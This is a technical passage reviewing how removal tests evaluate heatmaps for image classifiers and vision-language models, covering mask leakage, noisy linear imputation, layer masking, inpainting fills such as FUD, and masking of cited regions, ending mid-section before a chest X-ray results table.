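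The leak is large on real pictures too. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, using only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full pictures. The heatmaps came from a classifier that took the whole picture as input, so the masks could contain more information than the object's outline.

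They also trained a small network to find the filled pixels. When the fill was the average colour, the network made almost no mistakes, so a retrained classifier could detect the mask too. Neither experiment proves that the retrained classifiers used the mask, but the ROAR results for the same heatmap suggest that they did. Accuracy fell only from 74.9% with 10% of the pixels removed to 73.7% with 70% removed. Redundant pixels could also keep accuracy nearly flat, but a visible mask that almost reveals the class is probably part of the explanation.

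### Making the mask hard to find

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, uses a fill that blends in with the surrounding pixels.

1. Assume that each removed pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12, so the weights add up to 1.
2. Write one equation of this kind for every removed pixel. Use the true values of neighbours that are still visible and treat removed neighbours as unknowns.
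3. Solve all the equations together.
4. Add a little random noise, so that a model can't detect the fill by noticing that some pixels are exact averages of their neighbours.

Suppose two adjacent pixels are missing, with unknown values *p* and *q*, and their visible neighbours contribute 0.50 to the first and 0.15 to the second. Then *p* = 0.50 + *q*/6 and *q* = 0.15 + *p*/6, which gives *p* = 0.54 and *q* = 0.24. A large hole produces thousands of linked equations, but each involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve them quickly.

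The small network was much worse at identifying these filled pixels. Rong and colleagues also ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. With the average colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. The new fill raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.58. Smoothed integrated gradients had ranked worst of four related methods in one order and best in the other, but with the new fill it came first in both.

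The new fill also made retraining less important. When the most important pixels were removed first, rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when the fill was the average colour. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the retraining, and call the resulting test ROAD ("remove and debias"). Testing one heatmap method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

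The new fill improved agreement less reliably on larger photographs. On Food-101, it raised the correlation between the two removal orders from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but lowered the correlation from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining. ROAD skips retraining, so the recommended version of the test became less consistent on this dataset. Rong and colleagues point out that many curves were close together, so small differences could change the rankings. The Food-101 result is still a good reason not to assume that the CIFAR-10 result holds for other datasets.

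Another way to hide the mask is to fill it with pixels that belong in the picture. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses classifiers with a backdoor, which are trained to output a chosen category whenever a planted trigger appears. The tester replaces the pixels a heatmap marks with the corresponding pixels from the same photograph without the trigger. These pixels contain no evidence for the chosen category, so the mask leaks almost nothing about it. But the method requires a planted cue, so it can't test which natural cues an ordinary model relies on.

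### Why blurry heatmaps score well

The shape of the mask still affects the score when the fill is hidden. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal without going back to its source can destroy information about the source but can't add any. Blurring a heatmap without using the model therefore can't add information about the model, so a better score after blurring isn't evidence that the heatmap has become more informative.

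Song and colleagues processed heatmaps either by blurring them or by replacing each pixel's score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. They used three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap (including simple baselines) and three fractions of pixels removed, which makes 81 comparisons for each kind of processing. The table shows how often the processed heatmap did better than the original.

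| Test | Highest nearby score | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts show the direction of the change, but not its size, and some of the differences were small.

The theorem is also consistent with another explanation. Blurring a grainy photograph adds no information about the scene, but it can bring each pixel's brightness closer to its true value. Blurring a speckled heatmap might similarly remove noise and produce a better ranking of the regions the model used, so some of the improvement in score could be legitimate.

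A simpler experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence of a bias. Song and colleagues removed either randomly scattered pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained the classifier. Neither mask contains any information about the model. With half the picture removed, accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for the rectangle. Scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from the visible ones around them, but a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head.

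Blurring a heatmap joins its scattered peaks into larger patches, which makes its mask more like the rectangle. Song and colleagues measured this with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask pixels, which is low when the mask consists of a few solid patches. In a straight-line fit across the heatmap methods, total variation accounted for 82–95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed. The effect of blurring did not hold for Grad-CAM, because its heatmaps are already coarse.

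Noisy linear imputation may even add to the bias, because it can restore a scattered pixel quite accurately from its neighbours but can only fill a large hole with a smooth blur. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, still uses ROAD to protect against leakage. A tester who uses ROAD or ROAR should at least report the total variation of the masks, as Song and colleagues recommend. A random control made of patches of similar size would also help, since a heatmap may beat scattered random pixels simply by being blurry.

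### Leakage without retraining

A classifier that was never trained on masked pictures can also respond to the shape of a hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by covering objects in ImageNet photographs with masks that followed their outlines exactly. They cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the picture. The rearranged mask covers the same area as the original but no longer has the object's shape.

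Accuracy should be higher with the broken mask, because it leaves parts of the object visible. But if the network can identify the object from the mask's outline, accuracy will also be fairly high with the intact mask, and the difference between the two will shrink. For categories with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks, the difference was much smaller with black or grey fills than with layer masking, a method that Balasubramanian and Feizi designed to hide the mask from the network. The colour of the fill probably contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey.

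The fill can also mislead the classifier. With a black fill, the classifier often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, apparently because it treated the black shape as a black bird. Someone who attributed these errors to losing the bird's pixels would underestimate how much the classifier could get from the background, whereas the same reasoning would lead them to overestimate it with the sunglasses.

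Layer masking applies the mask inside a convolutional network instead of only to the picture.

1. Empty the masked area, then fill a thin margin just inside its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values. This prevents a sharp edge.
2. Apply the layer's filters.
3. Mark each output as visible if its filter covered at least one visible value, and as masked otherwise.
4. Repeat these steps at the next layer, using the new outputs and the new mask.
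5. When the network averages its features over the whole picture at the end, include only the visible positions.

Of the three methods, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy when the mask had the object's shape and the highest when the mask was broken. Its high accuracy with broken masks makes it unlikely that layer masking simply does more damage to the network. The best explanation for its low accuracy with object-shaped masks is that it lets through less information about the shape.

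Layer masking isn't always the best choice. When Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random square patches, the area under the accuracy curve for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.577 with layer masking and 0.240 with grey. For a ResNet-50 that had seen grey patches during training, it was 0.605 with layer masking and 0.723 with grey. But training on grey patches didn't remove the leak, since that network still appeared to use the mask's shape to recognise sunglasses.

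For vision transformers, the tester can drop the masked patches' tokens instead of filling the region with a colour. This leaves only a coarse outline that follows the patch edges. But the remaining tokens still encode their positions, so a model could in principle infer the shape of the gap.

### Masks that support a wrong answer

A mask can also make a classifier choose a class to which it gave a probability near zero for the full picture. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) took a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird that their network labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.99, while giving "frog" at most 0.00001. They then searched for a heatmap that would support "frog" when the highest-ranked pixels stayed visible and the rest were grey. The average probability of "frog", over all possible numbers of visible pixels, rose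 to about 0.71. A similar search on a picture of a ship raised "cat" to about 0.18.

Insertion tests usually check only whether the top-ranked pixels support the model's own answer. Gupta and colleagues compare this to accepting a proof without checking whether the same method could also prove something false. They borrow two conditions from logic, completeness (every true statement can be proved) and soundness (no false statement can be proved).

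Let *f*(*a*) be the probability the model gives to answer *a* for the full picture, and *g*(*a*) the area under the insertion curve for a heatmap made to support *a*. The scores are

completeness = min[*g*(*a*) / *f*(*a*), 1]

soundness = min[*f*(*a*) / *g*(*a*), 1]

Completeness is low when the heatmap fails to recover the support an answer had in the full picture, and soundness is low when it creates support that wasn't there. Gupta and colleagues take the lowest score over all the answers and average it over many pictures. They also set minimum values so that tiny probabilities don't dominate the results. With their minimum of 0.001 for *f*, the "frog" mask has a soundness of about 0.001/0.71, or 0.0014.

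In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, the model gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. The paper compares two versions of its own heatmap method, which differ in how strongly they favour smooth masks.

| | Full picture | Smoother mask | Less smooth mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for "desk" | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Support for "desktop computer" | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
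| Lower completeness score | | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Lower soundness score | | 0.89 | 0.44 |

An ordinary insertion test would rank the less smooth mask higher because it gives "desk" more support. But the same method also more than doubles the support for "desktop computer", so its support for "desk" is less convincing.

A small linear model shows why smoothness can help. Suppose four pixels in a row contribute 3, −1, 2 and −1 to the output, and a positive total means "yes". The full picture totals 3, so the answer is "yes". If any two pixels can be kept, keeping both −1s changes the answer to "no". But if the two pixels must be neighbours, the total is 2, 1 or 1, so the answer is always "yes". Gupta and colleagues prove a more general version of this for linear classifiers with randomly shuffled inputs.

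Their experiments show the same trade-off. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, their standard method scored 0.84 for both completeness and soundness. Weakening the preference for smooth masks raised completeness to 0.87 but lowered soundness to 0.65. Smoother heatmaps may therefore get an undeserved advantage in ROAR, but their smoothness may still have some value because it makes them harder to tailor to a wrong answer.

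The linear example also suggests that mask leakage doesn't fully explain the "frog" result. Gupta and colleagues attribute such results to the positions of the grey pixels, but a search can also produce "frog" by hiding the evidence for "bird" and keeping the few patches that look slightly like a frog. Either way, if a model gives an answer when only some pixels are visible, that doesn't show that those pixels produced the answer in the full picture.

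A method can score well on soundness by making one heatmap for the model's own answer and returning it for every other answer, so that it never makes a heatmap to support a wrong one. When Gupta and colleagues did this with their own method, its soundness rose sharply. They suggest also checking completeness for other answers to which the model gave a reasonably high probability, because this trick scores badly there. They regard completeness and soundness as a sanity check, not as proof that a heatmap is safe to rely on.

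### Boxes and outlines for region citations

A tester removing a region that a vision-language model has cited must decide how closely the mask should follow the object's outline. If the question is "Is there a stop sign?" and the tester blacks out exactly the sign, the model may answer "yes" because of the black octagon left on the pole. A rectangular mask hides the octagonal shape but may also cover the top of the pole and part of the road behind it.

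These two errors usually bias the result in opposite directions. Leakage from an outline helps the model keep its original answer, so the region looks less necessary than it was. A box hides surrounding context, which can change the answer and make the region look more necessary than it was. An unchanged answer under a box is therefore better evidence that the model didn't need the region than an unchanged answer under an outline. A changed answer is better evidence that the model did need the region when the mask is a tight outline, as long as a matched control changes the answer much less often.

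*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) shows why it helps to use several masks. The study used 15 categories, such as sunglasses and ski, whose surroundings give strong clues to the object. Each object was covered with a grey patch of the same shape, a grey box or a box filled with neighbouring background. With each mask, a standard vision transformer still chose the original category out of 1,000 more than half the time. The boxes hid the object's outline, so the surroundings were probably responsible for most of the correct answers with boxes.

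The tester can also vary the margin around the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) converts an object's mask to a 24 by 24 grid of tokens and selects every token that the object touches. It then shrinks the selected area or expands it into neighbouring tokens. If the answer changes only after the mask extends well beyond the object, the model may have needed the surroundings, or the outline of the smaller masks may have revealed what the object was.

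Boxes still leak some information. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier only on objects against black backgrounds, so it had little chance to learn which backgrounds go with which objects. It scored about 23% on pictures with the objects boxed out, roughly twice chance, and they attribute this to the size of the boxes. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a rectangle might itself suggest a category such as "box" or "crate".

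A box's position can leak even more when the question is about position. If the question is whether a cup is left or right of a plate, covering the cup leaves a black box on the correct side. Covering an equal area on the other side of the plate would hide this clue but would also remove more of the picture.

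## Inpainting the removed region

A black box over a cup still shows where the cup was. An inpainter is a generative model that instead fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings, such as more tablecloth. If it does this well, the resulting image has no visible box or outline and is similar to the images the tested model was trained on. Inpainting therefore seems to avoid both mask leakage and the off-distribution problem.

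It also changes the question. With a black fill, the tester asks what the model would answer if the region were blank. With an inpainted fill, the tester asks what it would answer if something plausible stood there instead. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, express this as an average. Let *v* be the visible part of the picture and *u* some possible content for the removed region *R*. Then

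*f*(*x* without *R*) = E[*f*(*v*, *u*)], with *u* ~ *p*(*u* | *v*)

where E is the average over all possible contents, weighted by how likely each one is given the visible part. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a generative model that sees only *v* supplies the fills.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a ball on a tennis court, and the model gives "yes" a score of 0.90 when asked whether there is a ball. The tester removes the ball and has an inpainter fill the gap. Tennis courts often have balls on them, so the inpainter paints a new ball 60% of the time and empty court 40% of the time. The model gives "yes" 0.90 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The average score is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62, a drop of 0.28. A tester who used a single fill would record a drop of either 0 or 0.70, depending on whether the inpainter painted a ball.

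The average measures how much the region adds to what the surroundings already suggest, which can differ from what the model used. For example, a model might answer "yes" based only on whether the image contains a ball, while the inpainter always puts a ball on a tennis court. Removing the ball and inpainting the gap then never changes the answer, so the ball seems unnecessary. Keeping only the court and inpainting the rest also gives "yes", so the court seems sufficient, although the model doesn't use it.

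Chang and colleagues mainly used generative fills to build heatmaps, but they also used them in a deletion test. On 1,533 photographs, they inpainted pixels in the order each heatmap ranked them and counted how many it took to lower the classifier's score by a given percentage. Heatmaps built with the same inpainter required the fewest pixels. They concede that their method may be suited to the inpainter it uses, but add that heatmaps built with two simpler fills based on the surrounding pixels also beat those built with blur, noise or a flat colour.

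### A thousand birds

Agarwal and Nguyen made an early comparison of inpainting with ordinary fills in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020). They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled each hole in four ways and ran the results through a classifier.

| Fill | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
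| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that inpainting removes the evidence for the bird better than blur or grey does. This is probably partly because the other fills leave a bird-shaped hole. But low accuracy alone doesn't make a fill good, since accuracy was lowest with noise, which may just have confused the classifier. The inpainted result is more convincing because the pictures still looked normal.

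Two further results suggest that inpainting does less damage. When Agarwal and Nguyen slid a square patch over the area outside the box around the object, a grey patch changed the classifier's score by 0.09 on average and an inpainted one by 0.04. They also masked random parts of 200 pictures, 500 times each. With grey masks, the classifier put about a fifth of the results into three categories, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and a type of mushroom. With inpainting, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the categories. The concentration under grey masks is the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues later described, and inpainting removed most of it.

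The difference between 0.09 and 0.04 is harder to interpret, because an inpainter that repaints the grass exactly as it was will leave the score unchanged even if the classifier was using the grass.

Heatmaps made with inpainting also did better on an ordinary deletion test. When Agarwal and Nguyen replaced LIME's grey fill with inpainting, its average area under the deletion curve fell from 0.136 to 0.117. The test used a constant fill, which should, if anything, have favoured the original LIME, since its grey fill was also constant. This is decent evidence that inpainting improved the heatmaps rather than just making them better suited to the test.

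### Pushing the fill away from the answer

Zhu and colleagues try to stop the inpainter from painting a new ball. Their method, FUD (from the paper's title), uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture through many small changes.

1. Keep the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and replace the rest with random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model make the picture slightly more realistic, then put the kept pixels back.
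3. Repeat step 2 until the noise has gone. In the last 5% of the repetitions, also change the filled pixels so as to lower the classifier's score for its original answer.
4. Record the classifier's score for the finished picture.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with different fractions of the pixels kept, from 90% down to 10%.

A better heatmap should keep the score high for longer. Each change to the picture follows the sum of three terms:

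∇ log *p*(*x*) + ∇ log *p*(*v* | *x*) − ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here ∇ gives the direction of pixel change that increases a quantity fastest. The image prior, ∇ log *p*(*x*), which the diffusion model learned from ImageNet photographs, makes the picture more realistic. The term ∇ log *p*(*v* | *x*) keeps the visible pixels fixed, in practice by copying them back. In the last term, *p*(*y* | *x*) is the classifier's probability for its original answer *y*, and the minus sign pushes the fill away from that answer. This push comes late because the classifier's gradients carry little useful information while the picture is still mostly noise.

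The paper isn't entirely consistent. It fills the least important pixels in one place and the most important in another, and its pseudocode applies the push at the start instead of the end.

Zhu and colleagues tested FUD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 11 heatmap methods and two classifiers. To measure how unfamiliar the altered pictures were, they calculated how often an automatic detector would rate a random altered picture as stranger than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

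| Fill | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insertion and deletion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ROAD (noisy linear imputation) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD's pictures were the hardest to detect, but they could still be detected. On the ResNet, ROAD gave most of the same improvement without a generative model. FUD also takes about four seconds per picture at the settings used.

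FUD's curves were also smoother. Zhu and colleagues measured smoothness with a rank correlation that equals 1 when the score falls at every step. It rose for all 11 methods on both classifiers, including from 0.22 with ordinary masking to 0.69 with FUD for integrated gradients on the ResNet. They regard a steady decline as a sign of reliability, but when the least important pixels are removed first, the score for a good heatmap should stay nearly flat for a while and then drop. A steady decline could also come from the push, which can use more pixels at every step.

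The formula shows that the push lowers the score by design. If the method followed the three terms exactly, it would produce each fill *u* with a probability proportional to *p*(*u* | *v*) / *f*(*v*, *u*), so fills with low scores would become more common. The average score would then be

1 / E[1 / *f*(*v*, *u*)]

which is the harmonic mean of the scores and can never be higher than the ordinary average. On the tennis court it is 1 / (0.6/0.90 + 0.4/0.20) = 0.375, compared with 0.62 without the push. The share of fills with a new ball falls from 60% to 25%, which is what Zhu and colleagues want.

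However, the push makes any low-scoring fill more common, whatever the reason for its low score. Suppose ordinary empty courts make up 39% of the fills, and another 1% are empty courts whose texture confuses the classifier, so that it scores "yes" at 0.001. With the push, the confusing fills would make up 79% of the total, and the average score would be 0.08. The test would then mostly measure how easily the classifier can be confused.

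FUD doesn't follow the formula exactly, since it pushes only near the end. This may not help much, because diffusion models tend to form the large shapes in a picture early and the fine texture late. A late push is therefore better suited to adjusting texture than to removing a ball.

Zhu and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the push matters a great deal. They checked how closely the classifier's confidence tracked the share of pixels kept. The relationship stayed the same while only the image prior was acting, then strengthened sharply once the push began. The last of the noise disappears in the same steps, which may explain part of the change, and they show no curve without the push for comparison. They also decline to run the test in the opposite order because the push would "amplify adversarial effects", meaning small pixel changes that fool a classifier. The order they use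 carries the same risk, although it is probably smaller while the strongest evidence stays visible.

A tester could check this by scoring the finished pictures with a second classifier that was not used in the push. If its score also falls, the fill probably contains less evidence for the answer. If only the original classifier's score falls, the drop probably comes from quirks of that classifier. Running FUD with a random ranking, which was not among the 11 methods, would show how much of the decline occurs even when the ranking is uninformative.

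### Repainting with the second choice

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses an inpainter to replace the evidence for one category with evidence for another. The test takes the classifier's second most likely category, such as "wolf" for a picture of a husky, and has the image generator Stable Diffusion repaint the heatmap's highest-ranked patches with that category's name as the prompt. The heatmap passes if the classifier switches to that category. A switch to any other category, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count, so the test ignores the most obvious effects of strange inputs.

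Inpainting a highlighted region may change the model's answer to a second category. This is weaker evidence that the model relied on the region if the same heatmap method, applied to the inpainted image, attributes the new answer to patches that were neither inpainted nor already highlighted for the second category.

Cohen and colleagues judged the test by rescaling its scores to run from 0 to 1 and measuring how far the average heatmap method scored from a random ranking. On the classifier VGG, the distance was 0.55 with repainting, 0.42 with blur and 0.18 with ordinary deletion. On a vision transformer, repainting had no clear advantage over blur. They also found that people preferred the heatmaps the test ranked highest, but this preference is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible to people rather than faithful to the model.

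A large distance from random doesn't by itself show that the test is good, because the inpainter's abilities affect the result. Stable Diffusion can paint a wolf into one large hole more easily than into many scattered ones, and a random ranking produces scattered holes. Cohen and colleagues work with whole patches because the inpainter fills isolated pixels poorly. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM or FullGrad scores best in their test, while SmoothGrad, whose maps are more scattered, scores best in the ordinary tests. Some of the advantage of Grad-CAM and FullGrad may be deserved, but some may only reflect which holes are easy to paint in.

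The test also works only for categories that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for two of the classifiers. Cohen and colleagues inpaint at most half the picture because beyond that the inpainter often just adds another object.

### When the evidence comes back

The most basic failure of an inpainted removal test is that the inpainter can put back what was removed, such as by painting a new ball on a tennis court. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow around it. A faithful heatmap ranks the snow first, so the tester removes the snow, but the inpainter fills the gap to match the dog and the winter landscape, which restores the snow. The classifier's score hardly changes, so the faithful heatmap does badly on the test.

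Picard and colleagues give another example in which one heatmap marks scattered random pixels and another marks pixels in a more structured way. The inpainter rebuilds nearly the same picture in both cases, so the two heatmaps would get similar deletion scores. They conclude that inpainting doesn't resolve the trade-off between removing information and keeping the picture familiar. They support this only with examples, since none of the 11 fills they measured was an inpainter, but the reasoning is sound because any fill based on the rest of the picture can restore information that the rest implies.

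FUD's results suggest how large the effect can be. When Zhu and colleagues filled half of each picture using the ranking from integrated gradients, the results had a structural similarity of 0.948 to the originals, where 1 means identical. They count this as a sign of quality, and it does indicate realism, but it also means that nearly all of the picture is still there when the test is supposed to have removed half of it. The speckled heatmaps that integrated gradients produces probably contributed, since scattered holes are easier to restore than compact ones.

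Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim being tested. A new ball belongs in the average if the claim is that the original ball gave the model no information beyond what it could infer from the court. But the test is useless for showing that the model didn't use the ball whenever the inpainting puts a ball back.

### New evidence and artefacts

An inpainter can also add evidence that wasn't in the original picture. In the husky example, when the dog is removed, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow, and the extra snow, rather than the dog's absence, makes the classifier more confident. Similarly, when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird in 50 photographs and inpainted the background, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the scenery. It had not learned to generate a whole background from a single object, so inpainting is especially hard to use in insertion tests, which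 begin with almost nothing visible.

Inpainting errors can carry over into the text that vision-language models produce. Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, damaged the centre of 4,000 photographs, repaired it with three versions of Stable Diffusion and had models caption the results. In one example, "a man in a blue shirt" became "a woman in a blue shirt", and in another, a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail". The repaired pictures looked coherent, and the models described the inpainted content as if it were part of the original scene.

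The table shows how far the captions moved towards or away from human-written captions in meaning when the centre had been completely blacked out before the repair.

| Inpainter | Captions from BLIP | Captions from Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −2.8% | −4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | −0.6% | −2.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | −17.9% | −24.6% |

The choice of inpainter matters, and the newest version, version 3, did worst, possibly because of its settings. Yashwante and colleagues ran it at a lower strength, which keeps more of the damaged input, because higher strengths overwrote large parts of the picture or left the hole blank. When they degraded the centre without blacking it out, captions for the images version 3 inpainted were about as good as those for the originals.

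These numbers don't directly measure artefacts. Blacking out a man's face removes the information that he is a man, so even a perfectly realistic repair could show a woman. Yashwante and colleagues also gave the inpainter the original captions as prompts because they wanted it to restore the content, whereas in a removal test the inpainter should not restore it. They found that a separate vision transformer's attention changed most inside the repaired area, but either artefacts or new content would have that effect.

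The study still shows that a realistic fill is not neutral. If the inpainter replaces the man with a woman and the answer changes, the change may be partly a response to the woman, so the tester can't attribute all of it to removing the man.

### Changing the inpainter

Every inpainter has biases, such as adding balls to tennis courts, that can skew results in the same direction throughout a study. The best check so far is in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026), which repeats its main tests with a different inpainter.

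They removed objects one at a time from 307 photographs using Google's image editor Nano Banana 2, which gave 1,306 altered pictures. Nineteen vision-language models described each original and each altered picture five times in one sentence. An object's importance is

1 − average similarity between the two sets of descriptions

where a language model converts each sentence into a vector and the average covers all 25 pairs. The study also collected 16,603 descriptions from people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. In 57–65% of the scenes, depending on the model, the object that mattered most to the model was also the one that mattered most to people. Two groups of people agreed in 73%. Compared with people, the models responded more to the removal of large or central objects and less to the removal of a person.

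Having people describe the same altered pictures is a useful control because it shows whether a clumsy fill changed their descriptions as well as the models'. It does not rule out that the inpainter left traces that affect only models, or that regular patterns in its fills affect models more than people.

Wen and colleagues therefore removed all 1,306 objects again with MAT, an older inpainter that works differently, and reran all 19 models. The models still agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other, and the differences in what they responded to remained, so the findings are unlikely to come from the biases of Nano Banana 2 alone. However, Wen and colleagues report no new descriptions from people, which weakens the check. If the models and the people saw different altered pictures, that difference could itself lower the agreement. The two inpainters may also share biases,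 since both were trained on ordinary photographs.

Two people compared each altered picture with the original to confirm that the object was gone, and the researchers reviewed every picture that either person rejected. The researchers also measured changes outside the removed area, since an image editor may alter the whole picture. For instance, when Nano Banana 2 removed a television, it also removed the pink glow on the wall behind it. Such changes were only weakly related to the size of the object (a correlation of −0.17), and nearly all the models responded to them about as much as people did.

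A model may still mention an object after inpainting has removed it cleanly. In one scene, once the fishing rod was gone, people stopped mentioning fishing and described the remaining equipment as rubbish. Many models still inferred the rod from its surroundings or described it as if it were there. The rod therefore wasn't necessary for those descriptions, but the models may well have used it when it was visible.

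Wen and colleagues also compared the removal results with three kinds of heatmap for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B. The heatmaps' rankings of the objects had a weak negative correlation with the objects' measured importance, averaging between −0.24 and −0.34 depending on the heatmap. This is evidence against the heatmaps, but the negative correlation is also a little suspicious, because a heatmap that was simply poor would more likely have a correlation near zero. Each object's score was its highest pixel value in the heatmap, which favours large objects, and large objects tended to matter more to the models, so the correlation should have been pushed up.

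### What to report with an inpainted test

Inpainting removes the black squares, the object's outline and most of the drift towards categories such as "maze", but the result then depends on what the inpainter painted. That is often a good trade, because a tester can see that a fill contains a ball but can't see how unusual a grey square is for a network. The tester has to inspect the fills to get this benefit. A careful study would do the following.

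- Use several fills for each region and report how much the scores vary, since the formula calls for an average.
- Have people, or a model other than the one under test, check whether the evidence has gone and whether anything relevant has appeared.
- Inpaint a matched control region that shouldn't matter, to estimate the effect of artefacts.
- Measure changes outside the removed region, or copy the original pixels back there.
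- Repeat the test with a different inpainter and with a plain fill such as blur.
- If the method pushes the fill away from the answer, report the results without the push as well.

The most useful check is whether a fill brings back the removed evidence, because it lets the tester separate the fills. On the tennis court, the score stays at 0.90 when a ball comes back and falls to 0.20 when the court is empty. The drop of 0.70 on the empty courts is a better measure of whether the model needed to see a ball than the average drop of 0.28. The average includes the fills where a ball came back, which makes the ball look fairly unimportant.

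## Masking the regions that vision-language models highlight or cite

To test a region that a vision-language model highlights or cites, a researcher can run the model three times with the same question.

1. Show the model the intact picture, and record its answer and the region.
2. Mask the region and ask again.
3. Restore the region, mask a matched control instead, and ask again.

If masking the region changes the answers much more than masking the control does, the model probably relied on something in the region. However, the same fill can disrupt the model more in one place than in another, which could also explain the difference.

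The masked region may be the highest-scoring part of a heatmap, or the model may supply it. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026), for example, prompts Qwen3.6-27B for an answer and a box around every object or region "that your answer is based on". The model must give one box per object when counting, and an empty list if the object in the question isn't in the picture. Many studies instead mask the object that the question names. That shows whether the model needed the obvious evidence, but it doesn't test an explanation, because the region came from the question rather than from a heatmap or the model. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) defines evidence as the regions whose alteration changes the model's distribution of answers, so regions chosen this way would pass a similar masking test almost automatically.

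Training can improve a model's answers without improving its boxes. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about medical images. Training on answers alone raised its accuracy on yes-or-no and one-word questions in the SLAKE dataset from 64.6% to 77.1%, but the model gave no usable box in response to any of 418 requests to locate something. When they added training examples with shuffled boxes, accuracy was 79.7% and the model gave a box every time, nearly always in the wrong place. The model was asked for boxes and answers separately, so these results don't show what happens when one response contains both.

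The reverse test checks whether the region alone is enough for the model to reach its answer, by filling the rest of the picture or cropping to the region. It needs an empty picture or a control region for comparison. Cropping can show the model the region at a higher resolution, and so give it details it didn't have when it first answered.

### Accuracy and answer margins

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy over many questions, but it can mislead when the model was wrong before masking. If a model misreads a sign and then guesses correctly once the sign is masked, accuracy rises even though the model had relied on the sign. Counting how often masking changes the answer avoids this problem.

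Both measures miss a loss of support that is too small to change the answer. Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, use a finer measure for multiple-choice questions about medical images:

margin = log *p*(right answer) − log *p*(strongest wrong answer)

specific effect = (drop in margin from masking the region) − (drop in margin from masking the control)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10. Masking the region lowers "yes" to 0.60, and masking the control lowers it to 0.80. The log-odds margin falls from 2.20 to 0.41 with the region masked, a drop of 1.79, and to 1.39 with the control masked, a drop of 0.81. The specific effect is the difference between these drops, 0.98. The model answers "yes" in all three cases, so accuracy doesn't change. To test reliance when the model is wrong, the tester can use the model's original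 answer instead of the correct one.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to lose support for the right answer when the relevant region is masked, as a larger model does. On retinal images, the specific effect was 2.023, compared with 0.786 for a model trained only on the larger model's answers to intact images. This means that masking the relevant region instead of a random one typically cut the odds of the right answer over its nearest rival by a factor of 7.6 in the first model and 2.2 in the second. Their accuracy on intact images differed by only 0.11 points, so similarly accurate models can differ greatly in how much they depend on a region. However, the training used the same kind of mask as the test, so the first model may partly have learned to respond to a mask over the relevant place.

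### A chest X-ray audit

Attention weights control how much each position in a model's text draws on each image patch, and developers often display them as heatmaps. In *Attention Without Grounding* (July 2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether these heatmaps mark the parts of a chest X-ray that affect the model's answer when it is asked whether a condition, such as an enlarged heart, is present. They covered each of 256 square patches in turn with grey and recorded how far the answer margin fell, which took 256 extra runs per image. They then calculated the rank correlation between the patches' attention weights and the falls in margin.

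The table gives the results on PadChest, a public collection of X-rays. MedGemma is a medical model, LLaVA-RAD is a radiology model and Qwen3-VL is a general-purpose one. The Qwen3-VL tests used a coarser grid of 64 patches because of memory limits.

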